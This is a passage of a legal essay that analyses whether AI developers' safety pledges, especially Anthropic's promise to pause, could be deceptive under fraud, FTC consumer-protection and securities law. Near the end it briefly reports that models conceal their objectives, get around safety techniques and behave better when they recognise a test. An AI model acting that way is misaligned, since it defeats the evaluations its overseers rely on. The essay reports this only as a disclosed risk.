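The common law adopted this idea as the doctrine of promissory fraud. Section 530 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of the common law for judges, covers statements of intention. According to its commentary, quoted in *New Rules for Promissory Fraud* (Ayres and Klass, 2006), a promise "necessarily carries with it the implied assertion of an intention to perform". A promise made without that intention is therefore fraudulent. Daily Journal's *The promise is the lie* gives a California example, *Lazar v. Superior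 Court* (1996). An employer promised a recruit a secure position and significant pay rises, although it was planning a merger that would eliminate the position and its policy limited annual rises to 2 or 3 per cent. The court allowed the claim of promissory fraud to proceed.

A harder case for the law is a promisor who intends to perform only if something else happens. In *Hillcrest Center v. Rone*, decided in Alabama in 1997, the owner of a commercial building told a tenant that she intended to buy the lot next door for parking. She didn't say that she meant to buy it only if she found a tenant for a new building there. The state's supreme court upheld a jury's finding of fraud. The result seems right, but every intention has conditions, and Klass (2009), in *A Conditional Intent to Perform*, tries to explain why this one made the owner's statement false.

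According to Klass, whether an unstated condition makes a promise misleading depends on how the promisor plans. Suppose the owner of a coffee shop agrees to buy the building next door, but intends to go through with it only if she gets a construction loan. She doesn't know whether she will get one, so she plans for both outcomes. Klass calls the loan a foreground condition. The owner would also reconsider if a Starbucks opened across the street, but she assumes this won't happen and makes no plans for it, so it is a background condition. On Klass's account, an ordinary promise conveys that the promisor's intention has no undisclosed foreground conditions, but conveys nothing about the countless background ones.

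A hidden condition makes a promise less likely to be kept than the listener thinks. Let P be the probability that someone who firmly intends to keep a promise will do so, and α the probability that the hidden condition will be met. The listener assumes the chance that the promise will be kept is P, but it is α × P. For example, a developer might pledge to pause without saying that it will do so only if rivals behave well enough. If readers put the chance of a firmly intended pause at 80 per cent, and there is a 50 per cent chance that rivals will behave well enough, the real chance of a pause is 40 per cent.

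Klass thinks this formula misses part of the harm, because a promisor with a foreground condition also behaves differently in the meantime. He discusses *Chung v. Kaonohi Center*, in which a Hawaii mall developer leased space to a food business in January 1972. The tenants arranged financing, ordered equipment and hired chefs. The landlords kept offering the space to others, found another tenant, and told the original tenants in June 1973 that they couldn't have the space. By looking for someone else, the landlords made themselves less likely to keep their promise. An AI developer that privately regards its pause as depending on rivals likewise has less reason to save money for the pause or plan how to keep its customers during it.

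An investigator can therefore look for evidence other than a confession. Anthropic later said that in 2023 it had hoped for government help with the hardest safeguards. If it had taken that help for granted, the help was a background condition and, by Klass's test, the pledge concealed nothing important. If it had considered the help uncertain and planned to go ahead without either the safeguards or a pause, it should have told readers. The word "hoped" suggests that it considered the help uncertain. But Anthropic also promised to keep enough money to afford a pause, as one would expect of a company that firmly intended to keep its pledge.

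Ayres and Klass are somewhat more forgiving of hidden conditions. They would allow one if the promisor has no special reason to expect trouble and the possibility isn't especially salient to the deal. They are also more tolerant of a promisor who would back out over bad news, such as rising costs, than of one who would back out for a better offer. A reckless rival is bad news, which helps the developer's case. But competition is so prominent in the AI industry that a developer could hardly call such a rival a remote possibility.

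All this applies better to conditional pledges than to revisable ones. A developer can firmly intend to pause, with no foreground conditions, while its board keeps the power to change the policy. Its statement of intention is then true, and a claim under section 530 fails. Ayres and Klass proposed a reform that would cover some of these cases. They argued that people care about a promisor's intention mainly because it indicates how likely she is to perform, so courts should normally read a promise as also representing that there is at least a 50 per cent chance of performance. A sincere promisor could then be liable for carelessly overstating the odds, and evidence of the odds could include how often she had failed to perform in the past. Courts at the time recognised no claim for negligent misrepresentation of this kind, and assumed that anyone who misstated her own intention must have known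 it.

### The duties to complete and to correct

A person doing business may ordinarily keep quiet. In the Supreme Court case *Laidlaw v. Organ* (1817), which Langevoort retells, a merchant named Organ learned that the War of 1812 had ended and bought tobacco from Laidlaw before the price rose. Chief Justice Marshall held that Organ had no duty to share the news. But Laidlaw had asked Organ whether there was any news, and Marshall sent the case back for a jury to consider whether Organ had deceived him.

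A person who chooses to speak about something must not tell only part of the truth. In *Kannavos v. Annino* (1969), the highest court of Massachusetts applied this rule to sellers who had advertised houses as income-producing apartments without mentioning that zoning rules forbade the use. The buyer could have checked the public records, but the court didn't treat his failure to do so as a bar to recovery. By the same reasoning, a developer that issues a confident summary of its safety policy may not be able to excuse an omission by pointing out that the full policy was already on its website.

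Section 551(2) of the Restatement contains two duties that bear on pledges. Clause (b) requires a party to disclose what it knows to be necessary to stop a partial or ambiguous statement from misleading. Clause (c) requires it to disclose later information that it knows will make an earlier true statement untrue or misleading. Both duties apply only between the parties to a business transaction, and the disclosure must come before the transaction is complete. The Oregon Supreme Court applied the first limit in *United States Nat. Bank of Oregon v. Fought* (1981), where a bank sued accountants who had kept quiet while their client diverted money that should have gone into an account the bank controlled. The court held that the section did not cover the accountants because they were not in a business transaction with the bank.

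So a developer owes these duties to a customer about to sign a contract, and arguably to a recruit about to accept a job, but not to legislators, rival developers or members of the public who buy nothing. Whether a customer has a claim also depends on when they signed. If a developer pledges in January to pause, decides privately in June to drop the pledge, and publishes the change in July, a customer who signs in late June because of the pledge has a good argument under clause (c). A customer who signed in February does not, because the January statement was still true when the deal closed.

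The law is less clear on how long a listener may keep relying on an old statement. The Oregon Supreme Court traced the duty to correct to three early cases and called them a "slender reed". Two of them conflict, though both concerned merchants who had accurately described their finances and later bought goods on credit after their position had worsened. A Maine court found fraud where the merchant had agreed that his statement would count as renewed with every purchase. A Minnesota court found no false representation where 15 to 18 months had passed. A pledge that stays on a company's website under a heading such as "our current policy" looks more like the statement in the Maine case.

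People who have no transaction with the speaker may still sue for deceit, as the Oregon court confirmed when it sent the bank's case back for a finding on the accountants' intent. Under other sections of the Restatement, a speaker who knows that a half-truth is materially misleading commits fraud and is liable to those he expects to rely on it who lose money by doing so. These sections cover more people than section 551 but require proof of a guilty state of mind. Good motives are no defence for a speaker who intended to mislead, according to the treatise quoted in *Nielsen v. Adams*, a Nebraska case in Open Casebook's *Misrepresentation*. A developer that deliberately made its pledge look firmer than it was, hoping to persuade rivals to adopt one too, therefore could not cite the public benefit as a defence. An honest and reasonable belief that the pledge was as firm as it sounded would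 be a defence.

### A promise that binds nobody

In contract law, a promise that its maker may abandon at will is called an illusory promise. An example is "I will buy your car next month unless I change my mind." The speaker commits to nothing, so even if the owner promises to hold the car in return, neither of them is bound. A small restriction on the right to withdraw can make such a promise binding. If the buyer must give thirty days' notice, he is committed for at least those thirty days, and courts usually accept that as enough. Anthropic's current policy requires only that a new version be published by the day it takes effect, which would give a court little basis for finding a similar commitment.

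Most safety pledges would fail as contracts even without this problem, because readers normally give nothing in exchange for them. That does not rule out a claim in deceit, which does not depend on a contract. The Oregon court traces this rule to *Pasley v. Freeman*, an English case of 1789. Under the commentary on section 530, a person deceived by a promise can sue in deceit even if the promise is unenforceable for lack of consideration.

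An illusory promise isn't necessarily deceptive. A man who promises to buy a car "unless I change my mind" deceives nobody, because the owner can see that he isn't bound. If he keeps the same freedom but leaves out those words, he misleads the owner, who then turns away other buyers because of a commitment that doesn't exist. A developer that writes "we commit" but keeps an unrestricted power to amend misleads its readers in the same way if they don't realise that the power extends to the promise itself.

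### Whether a duty to clarify would discourage pledges

The main objection to requiring more disclosure is that companies would respond by promising less. The common law makes this a serious worry, because a company that publishes no pledge has nothing to clarify. A cautious lawyer might replace "we will pause" with puffery such as "we care deeply about safety". The public would then lose a specific standard for judging the company, and employees would lose a text they could quote to management.

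A sentence saying that the board can withdraw the pledge would take only fourteen words, but it could make customers and regulators trust the pledge less. Much of that lost trust would have rested on a mistake, and the company has no good claim to keep it. But disclosure would also have a real drawback. Anthropic has said that its policy works partly by putting pressure on its own staff, and a prominent notice that the board may cancel the policy could weaken that pressure. A developer that wants to be believed can recover some of the lost trust by limiting its power to withdraw the pledge, for example by promising ninety days' notice.

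*On the Disclosure of Half-Truths and the Duty to Update* offers some theoretical support for the view that stricter rules needn't produce silence. It models a manager deciding what to tell investors. In the model, banning half-truths leads the manager to disclose a wider range of information and makes investors more suspicious when he says nothing. A duty to update doesn't change his first disclosures, but it increases what he discloses over time. However, the manager is reporting information he already has, while a developer making a pledge is choosing whether to restrict its own future conduct, so a rule that improves reporting might still discourage promises.

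The record of actual pledges is more encouraging. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both said in 2025 that their safeguards might depend on what rivals do, and both still published frameworks. Large developers covered by California's SB 53 can't stay silent anyway, though they can still make weaker promises in their frameworks. Ayres and Klass would let a promisor disclaim the usual implication that she intends to perform, because they see no reason to deter people who are open about their uncertainty. They would still hold her liable if she secretly intended not to perform.

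Companies would probably prefer a clear rule about what to disclose to the risk that a court will decide, years later, that readers drew an inference nobody had thought to rule out. A lawyer has more reason to advise against a pledge whose implications she can't predict than one with a known warning attached.

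## Consumer-protection law: net impression and omitted conditions

A developer that honestly believed its pledge was firm could still violate Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act. The FTC considers what the company's words were likely to make people believe, and it need not show that anyone meant to mislead them.

The FTC's 1983 policy statement condenses its earlier cases into a three-part test for deception. A company's representation, omission or practice must be likely to mislead, the consumers at risk must be acting reasonably in the circumstances, and the misleading point must be material to their choices. Because the first element requires only a likelihood of misleading consumers, the agency could bring a case over a safety pledge without finding a subscriber who had believed it.

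Proof of intent still helps, because if a company intended its words to be read a certain way, the FTC presumes that the reading is reasonable and infers that it mattered to readers. An internal Anthropic email stating that customers should believe the promise to pause would hold whatever competitors did would therefore help greatly to prove two of the three elements. Without such an email, the agency would have to start from the published text.

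### Half-truths and pure omissions

The FTC's most careful discussion of silence is *In the Matter of International Harvester Company* (1984), a case about tractors. Since 1939, the company had made about 1.3 million petrol tractors with the fuel tank close to the engine. If the cap came off while the tractor was hot, fuel could shoot up to 20 feet into the air and catch fire. The company described the danger in a 1958 service bulletin, but most owners got no adequate warning until 1980, when it wrote to about 630,000 customers. By then the eruptions had killed at least one person and burned eleven others. An administrative law judge found the company's silence both deceptive and unfair. The commissioners agreed that it was unfair but held that it was not deceptive.

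They explained that a seller can deceive by telling half the truth. The makers of Geritol did this when they advertised the tonic as a cure for tiredness without mentioning that most tiredness has causes it can't treat. A seller can also deceive by staying silent when buyers will infer something false from the circumstances. A manufacturer selling an economy car with a top speed of 35 miles an hour would have to tell buyers, because they assume that any car can do at least 55.

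The commissioners declined to treat pure omissions as deceptive, even where buyers have a false belief the seller could have corrected. People can be wrong about countless things, and an advertisement that corrected them all would be unreadable. One of the commissioners' examples was a bean canner's policy on trade with Chile, which might matter to some shoppers but which nobody expects its advertisements to mention. Pure omissions also don't generally reflect a deliberate choice by the seller.

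The commissioners did not consider the silence about the tractors deceptive. By offering the tractors for sale, the company implied that they were reasonably safe, and the commissioners thought this was true because the accident rate was below 0.001 per cent over more than 40 years. They could still condemn the silence as unfair, but unfairness takes more proof than deception. The injury must be substantial, the practice's benefits must not outweigh it, and consumers must have had no reasonable way to avoid it.

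Silence about how revisable a safety pledge is would probably not meet the FTC's test for unfairness. A subscriber who feels let down by Anthropic has received the chatbot she paid for, and she can cancel. A catastrophe caused by a model that Anthropic had once promised to hold back would be a substantial injury, and no consumer could avoid it by shopping carefully. But stating more frankly in the 2023 policy that the pledge could be revised wouldn't have prevented the catastrophe. A consumer-protection case would therefore depend largely on whether the FTC can classify the omission as a half-truth.

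Silence about how revisable a safety pledge is can probably amount to deception. A developer that had never published a safety policy would be in the canner's position, but Anthropic told the public what it would do with dangerous models, described how it would amend the policy, and predicted that most amendments would be incremental. Under the FTC's 1983 statement, literally accurate words can still deceive if they create a reasonable but false expectation and the speaker doesn't disclose what would correct it. Anthropic could reply that the board's power to drop the pause altogether was a separate subject, on which it said nothing, but it is hard to separate how long a promise lasts from the promise itself.

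### Whether the warnings were prominent enough

The FTC would then consider the impression left by the document as a whole. Accurate text may not correct a misleading headline, because the FTC recognizes that a reasonable person may glance only at the headline. Fine print often fails for the same reason.

Whether fine print is adequate depends on how much it qualifies the main claim. Litton, which made microwave ovens, advertised a survey of independent service technicians. Small type disclosed that the survey covered only Litton-authorised agencies, and the FTC held this inadequate because it undercut the headline's description of who had taken part. But the FTC accepted small type disclosing that the technicians serviced "Litton and one other brand", because that qualification was "of only limited relevance".

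Anthropic can fairly argue that the warnings in version 1.0 of the RSP were prominent enough. The general warning appeared in the main text before the promise to pause, and anyone who meant to rely on a technical policy could be expected to read on to the amendment procedure on page ten. The FTC accepted a similar argument about a contest advertisement in *D.L. Blair*. The headline alone might have misled people, but nobody could enter the contest without reading the text that corrected it.

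Version 1.0 of Anthropic's policy included a warning that the policy would evolve, but it did not disclose that the pause itself might be removed. Listerine advertisements once stated that the mouthwash did not absolutely prevent colds, while promising that users would have fewer of them. The FTC held that the disclaimer did not correct the message. A remark that a policy will evolve has a similar weakness when the same document calls its requirements binding and forecasts incremental updates. Placing Anthropic's warning more prominently would not have supplied the missing information about the pause.

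Placement matters more for version 2.2, where the summary made an unconditional commitment and only the footnote on page thirteen mentioned rivals. This looks a lot like Litton's first piece of small type, because the condition covered the situation in which the commitment was most likely to be hard to keep. In a case about the supermarket chain Giant Food, the FTC adopted a finding that very few readers, if any, would bother to read a fine-print disclaimer.

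Anthropic's page for the British government has no qualification. It might not help Anthropic to point to the full policy elsewhere, since under the 1983 statement a deceptive first contact may break the law even if the buyer learns the truth before paying. The 2023 launch post is much easier to defend because it was short and openly provisional.

### What the FTC expects of a guarantee

Makers of ordinary goods also attach conditions to their promises, and the FTC has given them specific advice. Under its *Guides for the Advertising of Warranties and Guarantees* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2005), which the agency based on its own cases, a seller who advertises a "satisfaction guarantee" should disclose any material limit on it clearly enough for prospective buyers to notice and understand. One model advertisement guarantees satisfaction with Acme Spot Remover and, in the next sentence,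 tells dissatisfied customers to return the unused portion within 30 days for a full refund.

The guides treat the word "lifetime" the same way. A buyer can't tell whose life the seller means, even though the word sounds definite. The Code of Federal Regulations' *“Lifetime” and similar representations* (2024) gives two examples. A guarantee on a car's muffler lasts as long as the car runs, even if the buyer sells the car or gives it away, while a guarantee on a battery lasts only as long as the buyer owns the car. Either is acceptable if the advertisement states how long the guarantee lasts.

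"We commit to pause" similarly leaves the commitment's duration unclear. It might last as long as Anthropic does, as long as the board thinks it wise, or until a rival makes it hard to keep. If a muffler company could cancel its lifetime guarantee for existing customers by a board vote, the guides would plainly call for disclosing that in the advertisement itself.

Anthropic could fairly object that a guarantee comes with a purchase and the customer can usually enforce it, so she has good reason to assume that its terms are fixed on the day of sale. A Claude subscription gives the customer no right to a pause. The guides are also advice on how the FTC reads Section 5, not binding rules, and they were written for product advertising. Still, they show how little the agency usually asks of a company that makes a conditional promise, since the seller of the spot remover only needed to add one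 sentence in ordinary language next to the promise.

### What a reasonable reader would expect

The law protects consumers who interpret a message reasonably. In a 1963 case, the FTC observed that a few people may believe all Danish pastry comes from Denmark, but an American baker isn't liable for misleading them. An interpretation can still be reasonable if most consumers don't share it, so a company is liable if its words mislead a significant minority of reasonable people. It is also liable if its words have two reasonable meanings and one is false.

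This helps the FTC a good deal with a text as ambiguous as version 1.0. It would have been unreasonable to think that Anthropic would never change a word, since Anthropic said on the first page that it might. A more sensible reader would have expected Anthropic to revise the details but keep the promise to pause. The FTC wouldn't have to prove that the second reading was the only one or even the most common.

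Anthropic would answer that reasonable adults expect companies to change their policies, especially a first attempt in a field moving as fast as AI was in 2023. It could add that the FTC judges a drug advertisement aimed at doctors by how doctors would understand it. Many readers of the RSP were researchers, policy specialists and staff at rival companies, who could easily notice that a board's power to amend a policy includes the power to remove its main commitments.

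That argument works for specialists who read all of version 1.0, but less well for a subscriber who saw only the launch post or a news story about the pledge. The FTC asks, among other things, how familiar the public is with the product and whether people could have learned the omitted fact elsewhere. Few people had any experience of frontier safety frameworks in 2023, because hardly any existed. Even if they had looked up the amendment procedure, they would not have learned from it that competitive pressure might end the pause.

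The argument so far is about what readers probably assumed. The FTC sometimes presumes that an omission gave consumers a false belief, and sometimes requires evidence. It once charged a firm called Leonard Porter with selling unmarked souvenirs in Alaska that buyers allegedly mistook for handmade work by Alaska Natives. The commissioners looked at the souvenirs, couldn't tell what tourists assumed about them, and dismissed the complaint. They added that proof of what buyers assumed needn't be elaborate.

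People have had much longer to form expectations about souvenirs than about AI safety policies, so the commissioners would have little basis for presuming that readers expected the pause to survive amendment. A careful agency would run a survey or a copy test, which measures what people take from a text they are shown.

### Whether the pledge affected any purchase

A case about the RSP is most likely to fail on materiality, even though two of the FTC's presumptions seem at first to establish it. The agency presumes that express claims are material, on the theory that a business wouldn't advertise something its customers didn't care about. It also presumes that claims are material if they significantly involve health or safety, and in a case about Firestone tyres it demanded "scrupulous accuracy" on safety.

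Neither presumption fits this case well. Anthropic expressly claimed that it would pause if its safety procedures fell behind, but the challenged claim, that the promise would still be in force when it was needed, is only implied. Not every implied claim is covered by a presumption, and in a footnote to the 1983 statement the FTC promised to take "special caution" with those that aren't. The safety presumption is also a poor fit because Firestone's customers were worried about their own tyres, whereas the promise to pause concerned dangers that a future model might pose to the world. It did not make a subscriber any safer while she used Claude to draft letters in 2024.

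The advertising theory is also weaker here. Anthropic publicised the RSP, but its stated reasons for having one had little to do with selling subscriptions.

The FTC accepts consumers' preferences as they are and doesn't ask whether they are sensible. In explaining materiality, it quotes a legal commentary on the "more-or-less sentimental considerations" that ordinary people regard as important. Many shoppers pay extra for eggs from well-treated hens, and a customer may likewise prefer to buy from the AI company she thinks will behave best. A false claim about how the company will behave would distort her choice even if the product worked perfectly. The agency also presumes that omitted information is material when the seller knew, or should have known, that an ordinary consumer would need it to evaluate the product.

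So the case would probably depend on evidence of what customers cared about. The FTC accepts a reliable survey, credible testimony, or proof that people pay more for a product with the advertised feature than for a comparable one without it. Business customers might supply the best testimony. A hospital that chose Claude after comparing suppliers' safety policies will have kept a record of its reasons, whereas most individual subscribers have probably never heard of the RSP. But a business that large could have asked Anthropic for a contractual promise, which weakens its claim to have relied on a web page.

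The FTC may also be reluctant to bring the case. It looks closely before issuing a complaint about products that are cheap, frequently bought and easy to evaluate, because sellers who depend on repeat business have little to gain from deceiving people. Sayyed (2026) argues in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission’s Proposed Policy Statement* that many general-purpose AI services fit this description. That argument is reasonable for the quality of a chatbot's answers but weak for a safety pledge, which customers can't check by using the product and which might not be tested for years.

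### Commercial speech and its audience

In 2023, lawyers at Kelley Drye relied on the FTC's many cases about privacy programmes to argue that it could enforce AI companies' voluntary commitments. The agency has applied the same approach to AI developers. According to MediaPost's *FTC Warns AI Companies To Keep Privacy Promises*, it warned companies that sell access to their models that they may break the law by deceiving users about data collection, whether "by inclusion or by omission". But a company makes a privacy promise to the people whose data it collects. A safety framework has a much wider audience, which raises a constitutional problem.

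The First Amendment strongly protects what companies say in public debate but offers very little protection for misleading customers. In a note to its policy on disguised advertising, the FTC (2016) limited the policy to commercial speech. The factors it considers include whether the message promotes a product or describes its qualities, whether it appears in paid advertising space, and whether the speaker has a commercial motive. The note cites a 1988 decision about the tobacco company R.J. Reynolds for these factors. That case concerned an advertisement, written like an editorial, about a scientific study of smoking and heart disease.

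A safety framework has a possible commercial motive but few of the other features. It isn't a paid advertisement, it mentions products mainly to discuss their risks, and it takes a position on how society should govern a technology. Anthropic could plausibly describe the RSP as a contribution to a policy debate.

The 2002 California Supreme Court case *Kasky v. Nike* poses the greatest threat to this defence. Critics had accused Nike of tolerating abusive conditions in the Asian factories that made its shoes. Nike replied in press releases and in letters to newspapers, university presidents and athletic directors. Marc Kasky sued under California's consumer laws, alleging that the replies were false. Nike argued that it was taking part in a debate about globalisation. The court held, by four votes to three, that the statements were commercial speech because a company engaged in commerce had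 made factual claims about its own operations to an audience of likely buyers in order to promote its sales. The court said this audience could include reporters and others likely to pass the message on to buyers.

By that reasoning, the RSP could well be commercial speech. Anthropic sells AI models, the policy describes how it runs its own business, and journalists repeated the contents to people who buy chatbots. Nike's statements were about existing conditions in its factories, which it could check before speaking, whereas much of the RSP concerns what Anthropic would do in the future. But the board's power to withdraw the pledge, which matters most here, is closer to what Nike described, because it was a fact about the company on the day of publication and Anthropic knew it better than anybody.

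*Kasky* is also a less secure precedent than its fame suggests. The U.S. Supreme Court agreed to review it, then dismissed the case in 2003 without deciding the constitutional question. Nike settled, so no court ruled on whether its statements were false. The decision binds only California's courts. In 2004 the state's voters restricted private suits of this kind to people who have lost money or property, and Kasky had not claimed to have lost either.

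Consumer-protection law doesn't cover policymakers well. An official who decides not to press for regulation isn't deciding about a product, so the pledge isn't material to her in the FTC's sense. Courts also give companies wide latitude in what they tell governments about legislation. Anthropic's page for the British government is therefore the hardest of its statements for a consumer regulator to challenge, although it disclosed the least.

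Consumer-protection law protects members of the public only as actual or potential customers, but a regulator suing on behalf of subscribers could obtain an order that also benefits everyone else.

### What a successful case could win

The FTC usually remedies deception by ordering the company not to repeat it. Such an order might prohibit Anthropic from misrepresenting how firm its safety commitments are and require it to disclose, next to each commitment, any power to withdraw it. The FTC can sometimes also make a company correct false beliefs created by its past advertising, as it did with Listerine. An order making Anthropic keep its original promise and pause would be much harder to obtain, because the deception lies in the mismatch between the company's words and the facts, which the company can fix by changing its words.

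The FTC has had more difficulty getting money from companies since *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), in which the Supreme Court held that the provision the agency had long used to win refunds directly in federal court does not authorise them. The FTC can still seek refunds after its own administrative proceedings, but only by showing that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. A sincere developer with a vague amendment clause would have a good chance of avoiding that finding. The FTC can usually seek civil penalties only if the company later breaks the agency's order.

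States can often obtain penalties for a first violation. In Colorado, for example, the penalty for a deceptive trade practice can be up to $20,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026). Customers who sue under state laws generally have to show a loss, which here would be the part of the price they paid because of the pledge. Even if a court accepted that a typical subscriber had lost something, the loss might be a few dollars.

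### The FTC's 2026 proposal on steered AI

On July 7, 2026, the FTC published its proposed *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The agency argues that developers have marketed their systems as tools that try to give the best answer they can, and that consumers have come to expect this. In its view, a developer that then trains a model to put an undisclosed ideological aim ahead of accuracy has deceived consumers, whatever its motive. According to Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026), the agency generally excludes "hallucinations", the false answers that models give because of their technical limits.

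A developer could avoid liability by disclosing the aim, but the FTC would set a demanding standard. PPC Land reports that a disclaimer buried in the terms of service would not be enough, and that a notice shown once and afterward found only in fine print probably wouldn't be either. The further a system departs from what people expect, the more prominent and persistent the notice has to be.

Most of the opposition has concerned politics and state law. The FTC suggested that federal law overrides state rules that push developers to alter accurate outputs, and it singled out Colorado's AI law. EPIC (2026), a privacy group, answered that a company does not deceive anyone by obeying a state law and that the agency lacks the power to override such laws. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law (2026) and eight other organisations asked the FTC to withdraw the statement. So did the Electronic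 Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, which objected in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal* (Noble and Tsukayama, 2026) to the government making itself "the arbiter of truth". Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026) compared the proposal with the FTC's 1978 attempt to limit television advertising of sugary food to children, after which Congress cut back the agency's powers.

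Sayyed makes the objection most relevant to pledges. He accepts the FTC's positions on motive and disclosure, but argues that the agency assumed the implied promise instead of proving it. He thinks slogans such as "Meet your thinking partner" look like puffery. The agency also cited a figure that users accept AI outputs unchecked more than 90 per cent of the time. Sayyed replies that this may show that people rely on AI, but it doesn't show what they think the developer trained it to do. He would require evidence such as surveys or copy tests for each company and each statement.

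The public comment period ended on July 31, and the FTC does not appear to have adopted a final version. Even a final statement would only explain how the agency intends to apply Section 5. It would not create new duties, and a court could disagree with it.

If the FTC adopts the statement, parts of its reasoning would carry over to safety pledges. The agency is willing to find an implied promise in how a company presents itself generally, and a bold sentence beginning "we commit" is far more specific than a slogan about a thinking partner. Its rule about buried disclaimers would also count against the footnote on rivals in version 2.2. The marketing it quotes includes Anthropic's description of Claude as "safe, accurate, and secure". Selling a product as safe makes it easier for a regulator to argue that the company's safety policy is part of what customers are buying.

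But the proposal is about a hidden feature of a product that people are using now. A steered model gives a user a distorted answer to a medical question that day, whereas a developer's unstated power to amend its safety policy doesn't change the answers a subscriber gets. The FTC's complaint is also about secrecy, and Anthropic announced its amendments, so the agency would have to rely on what readers believed before the first amendment. Sayyed's objection would then apply in full, because what readers believed in 2023 is a question of fact that the policy's wording alone can't settle.

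## Securities law: half-truths, opinions and statements of intent

Investors who think a safety pledge misled them can sue for their own losses without waiting for a regulator to act. They usually sue under Rule 10b-5, which the SEC adopted in 1942. Paragraph (b) of the rule prohibits untrue statements of material fact in connection with buying or selling a security. It also prohibits leaving out a material fact if the omission makes the speaker's other statements misleading.

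The Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Macquarie* concerned omissions. Macquarie Infrastructure owned a business that stored bulk liquids, including high-sulphur No. 6 fuel oil. In 2016 the International Maritime Organization, a United Nations agency, adopted a rule cutting the sulphur allowed in ships' fuel to 0.5 per cent by 2020. Macquarie didn't discuss the rule in its filings. In February 2018 it announced that customers were taking less storage, partly because the market for No. 6 fuel oil was declining, and its shares fell by about 41 per cent.

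An investor, Moab Partners, argued that an SEC regulation obliged Macquarie to describe known trends of this kind, so its silence was fraud. The Court unanimously held that breaking the regulation was not enough. Moab had to point to something Macquarie had said and show that the silence made it misleading. Justice Sotomayor compared pure silence to a child not telling his parents he ate a whole cake, and a half-truth to the child telling them he had dessert.

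By that test, a promise to pause is a statement that an omission can make misleading. The Court also repeated an old example from contract law, in which a seller of land mentions two new roads that may run nearby but not a third that might cut the property in half. The footnote on rivals in version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy is open to a similar complaint, because Anthropic described that exception but not the extent of the board's ordinary power to amend. Anthropic could answer that it disclosed the power itself in the same section, and in *Macquarie* the Court expressly declined to say how to decide when a statement is a half-truth.

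### Shares in private companies

Rule 10b-5 covers any security, including shares in private companies. In 2018 the SEC charged Theranos, a private blood-testing company, with fraudulently raising more than $700 million from investors. Anthropic raised $13 billion privately in September 2025, while version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy was in force, and OpenAI's current and former employees sold about $6.6 billion of shares the following month. The rule would apply to any false or half-true statement made in connection with those sales.

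Private investors who sue must show that the speaker meant to deceive them or was reckless, that they relied on the statement, and that it caused their loss. Buyers of listed shares can often ask a court to presume reliance, on the theory that the market price already reflects what the company has said in public. Buyers of private shares usually have to show that they knew of the pledge. Those who negotiated directly with the company could also have asked about the amendment clause. The SEC does not have to prove reliance or loss, and under section 17(a) of the Securities Act it can bring some cases for negligence alone.

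### Registration statements

Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 is much stricter, but it applies only to the registration statement that a company files before selling shares to the public. Buyers can sue if the statement contains a material misstatement or half-truth, or if it omits a material fact that the law required the company to include. They don't have to prove intent, and the company is liable even for an honest mistake. Its directors and underwriters can escape liability by showing that they investigated properly. Moab's argument about the missing trend failed under Rule 10b-5(b), but it would be valid under Section 11.

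No SEC rule specifically requires a company to say whether it can change its safety policy. But a company must describe the material factors that make its shares risky, and the known trends that are likely to affect its results. A policy that could keep Anthropic's next model off the market is clearly such a risk, but the board's freedom to change that policy is less clearly one.

Securities law protects people mainly as investors. Suppose a fund thinks a strict promise to pause would cost Anthropic $20 billion in sales. If the fund learns that the board can cancel the promise, it will probably think the shares are worth more. The people with a grievance would be those who sold too cheaply because they believed the promise was firm. Rule 10b-5 protects sellers as well as buyers, but Section 11 protects only buyers. Some buyers might still care, because weaker safeguards make an accident,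 a lawsuit or harsh regulation more likely. How the share price moves after a pledge changes can be evidence of whether investors were worried about lost sales or about these risks.

### "We believe our safeguards are adequate"

Companies often state safety claims as beliefs. Omnicare, which supplied drugs to nursing homes, similarly wrote in the registration statement for a 2005 share offering that it believed its contracts complied with the law. The federal government later sued it, alleging that payments from drug makers were kickbacks. In *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion isn't an untrue statement of fact merely because it turns out to be wrong.

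Justice Kagan, writing for the Court, described three ways in which an opinion can still create liability:

- The speaker doesn't actually hold the opinion.
- The sentence contains a false fact. Kagan imagined a company saying it believes its televisions have the highest resolution because it uses a patented technology, when it uses no such thing.
- The speaker leaves out facts about how it formed the opinion, and those facts conflict with what a reasonable investor would assume. A company that writes "we believe our conduct is lawful" without having consulted a lawyer has probably misled investors in this way.

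If a developer writes in its registration statement, "we believe our safeguards are adequate," but its chief executive has privately told the board that they are not, the statement is insincere. If the developer adds "because outside experts could not break them" when the experts did break them, it has made a false statement of fact.

Omission is the more likely problem. Investors would assume that the developer had tested its safeguards before vouching for them, and that it had reason to trust the tests. The developer would mislead them if it didn't disclose that it had run no tests, or that its own researchers had concluded that the model behaved better when it recognised a test. Anthropic disclosed something similar in its prospectus. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes the company's warning that models have become better at getting around some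 safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that Anthropic's ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". An investor who had read that would struggle to claim that Anthropic had presented its tests as conclusive.

The Court did not expect companies to report every doubt. In another of Kagan's examples, a single junior lawyer questions a practice that six senior colleagues have approved, and the company does not have to disclose that lawyer's doubts. The same reasoning should apply to safety researchers. Most large developers employ somebody who thinks the safeguards are inadequate, and investors presumably know that, but they would want to know if the head of the testing team thought so.

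*Omnicare* was a Section 11 case, but appeals courts have since applied its reasoning to claims under Rule 10b-5, where the plaintiff must also prove intent or recklessness.

### "We intend to pause"

A statement of intention can mislead in the same three ways. The developer may not intend to do what it says. It may add a false statement of fact, such as "we intend to pause and have set aside the money to do so" when it has set aside nothing. Or it may intend to pause but leave out something about its plans that investors would assume did not exist.

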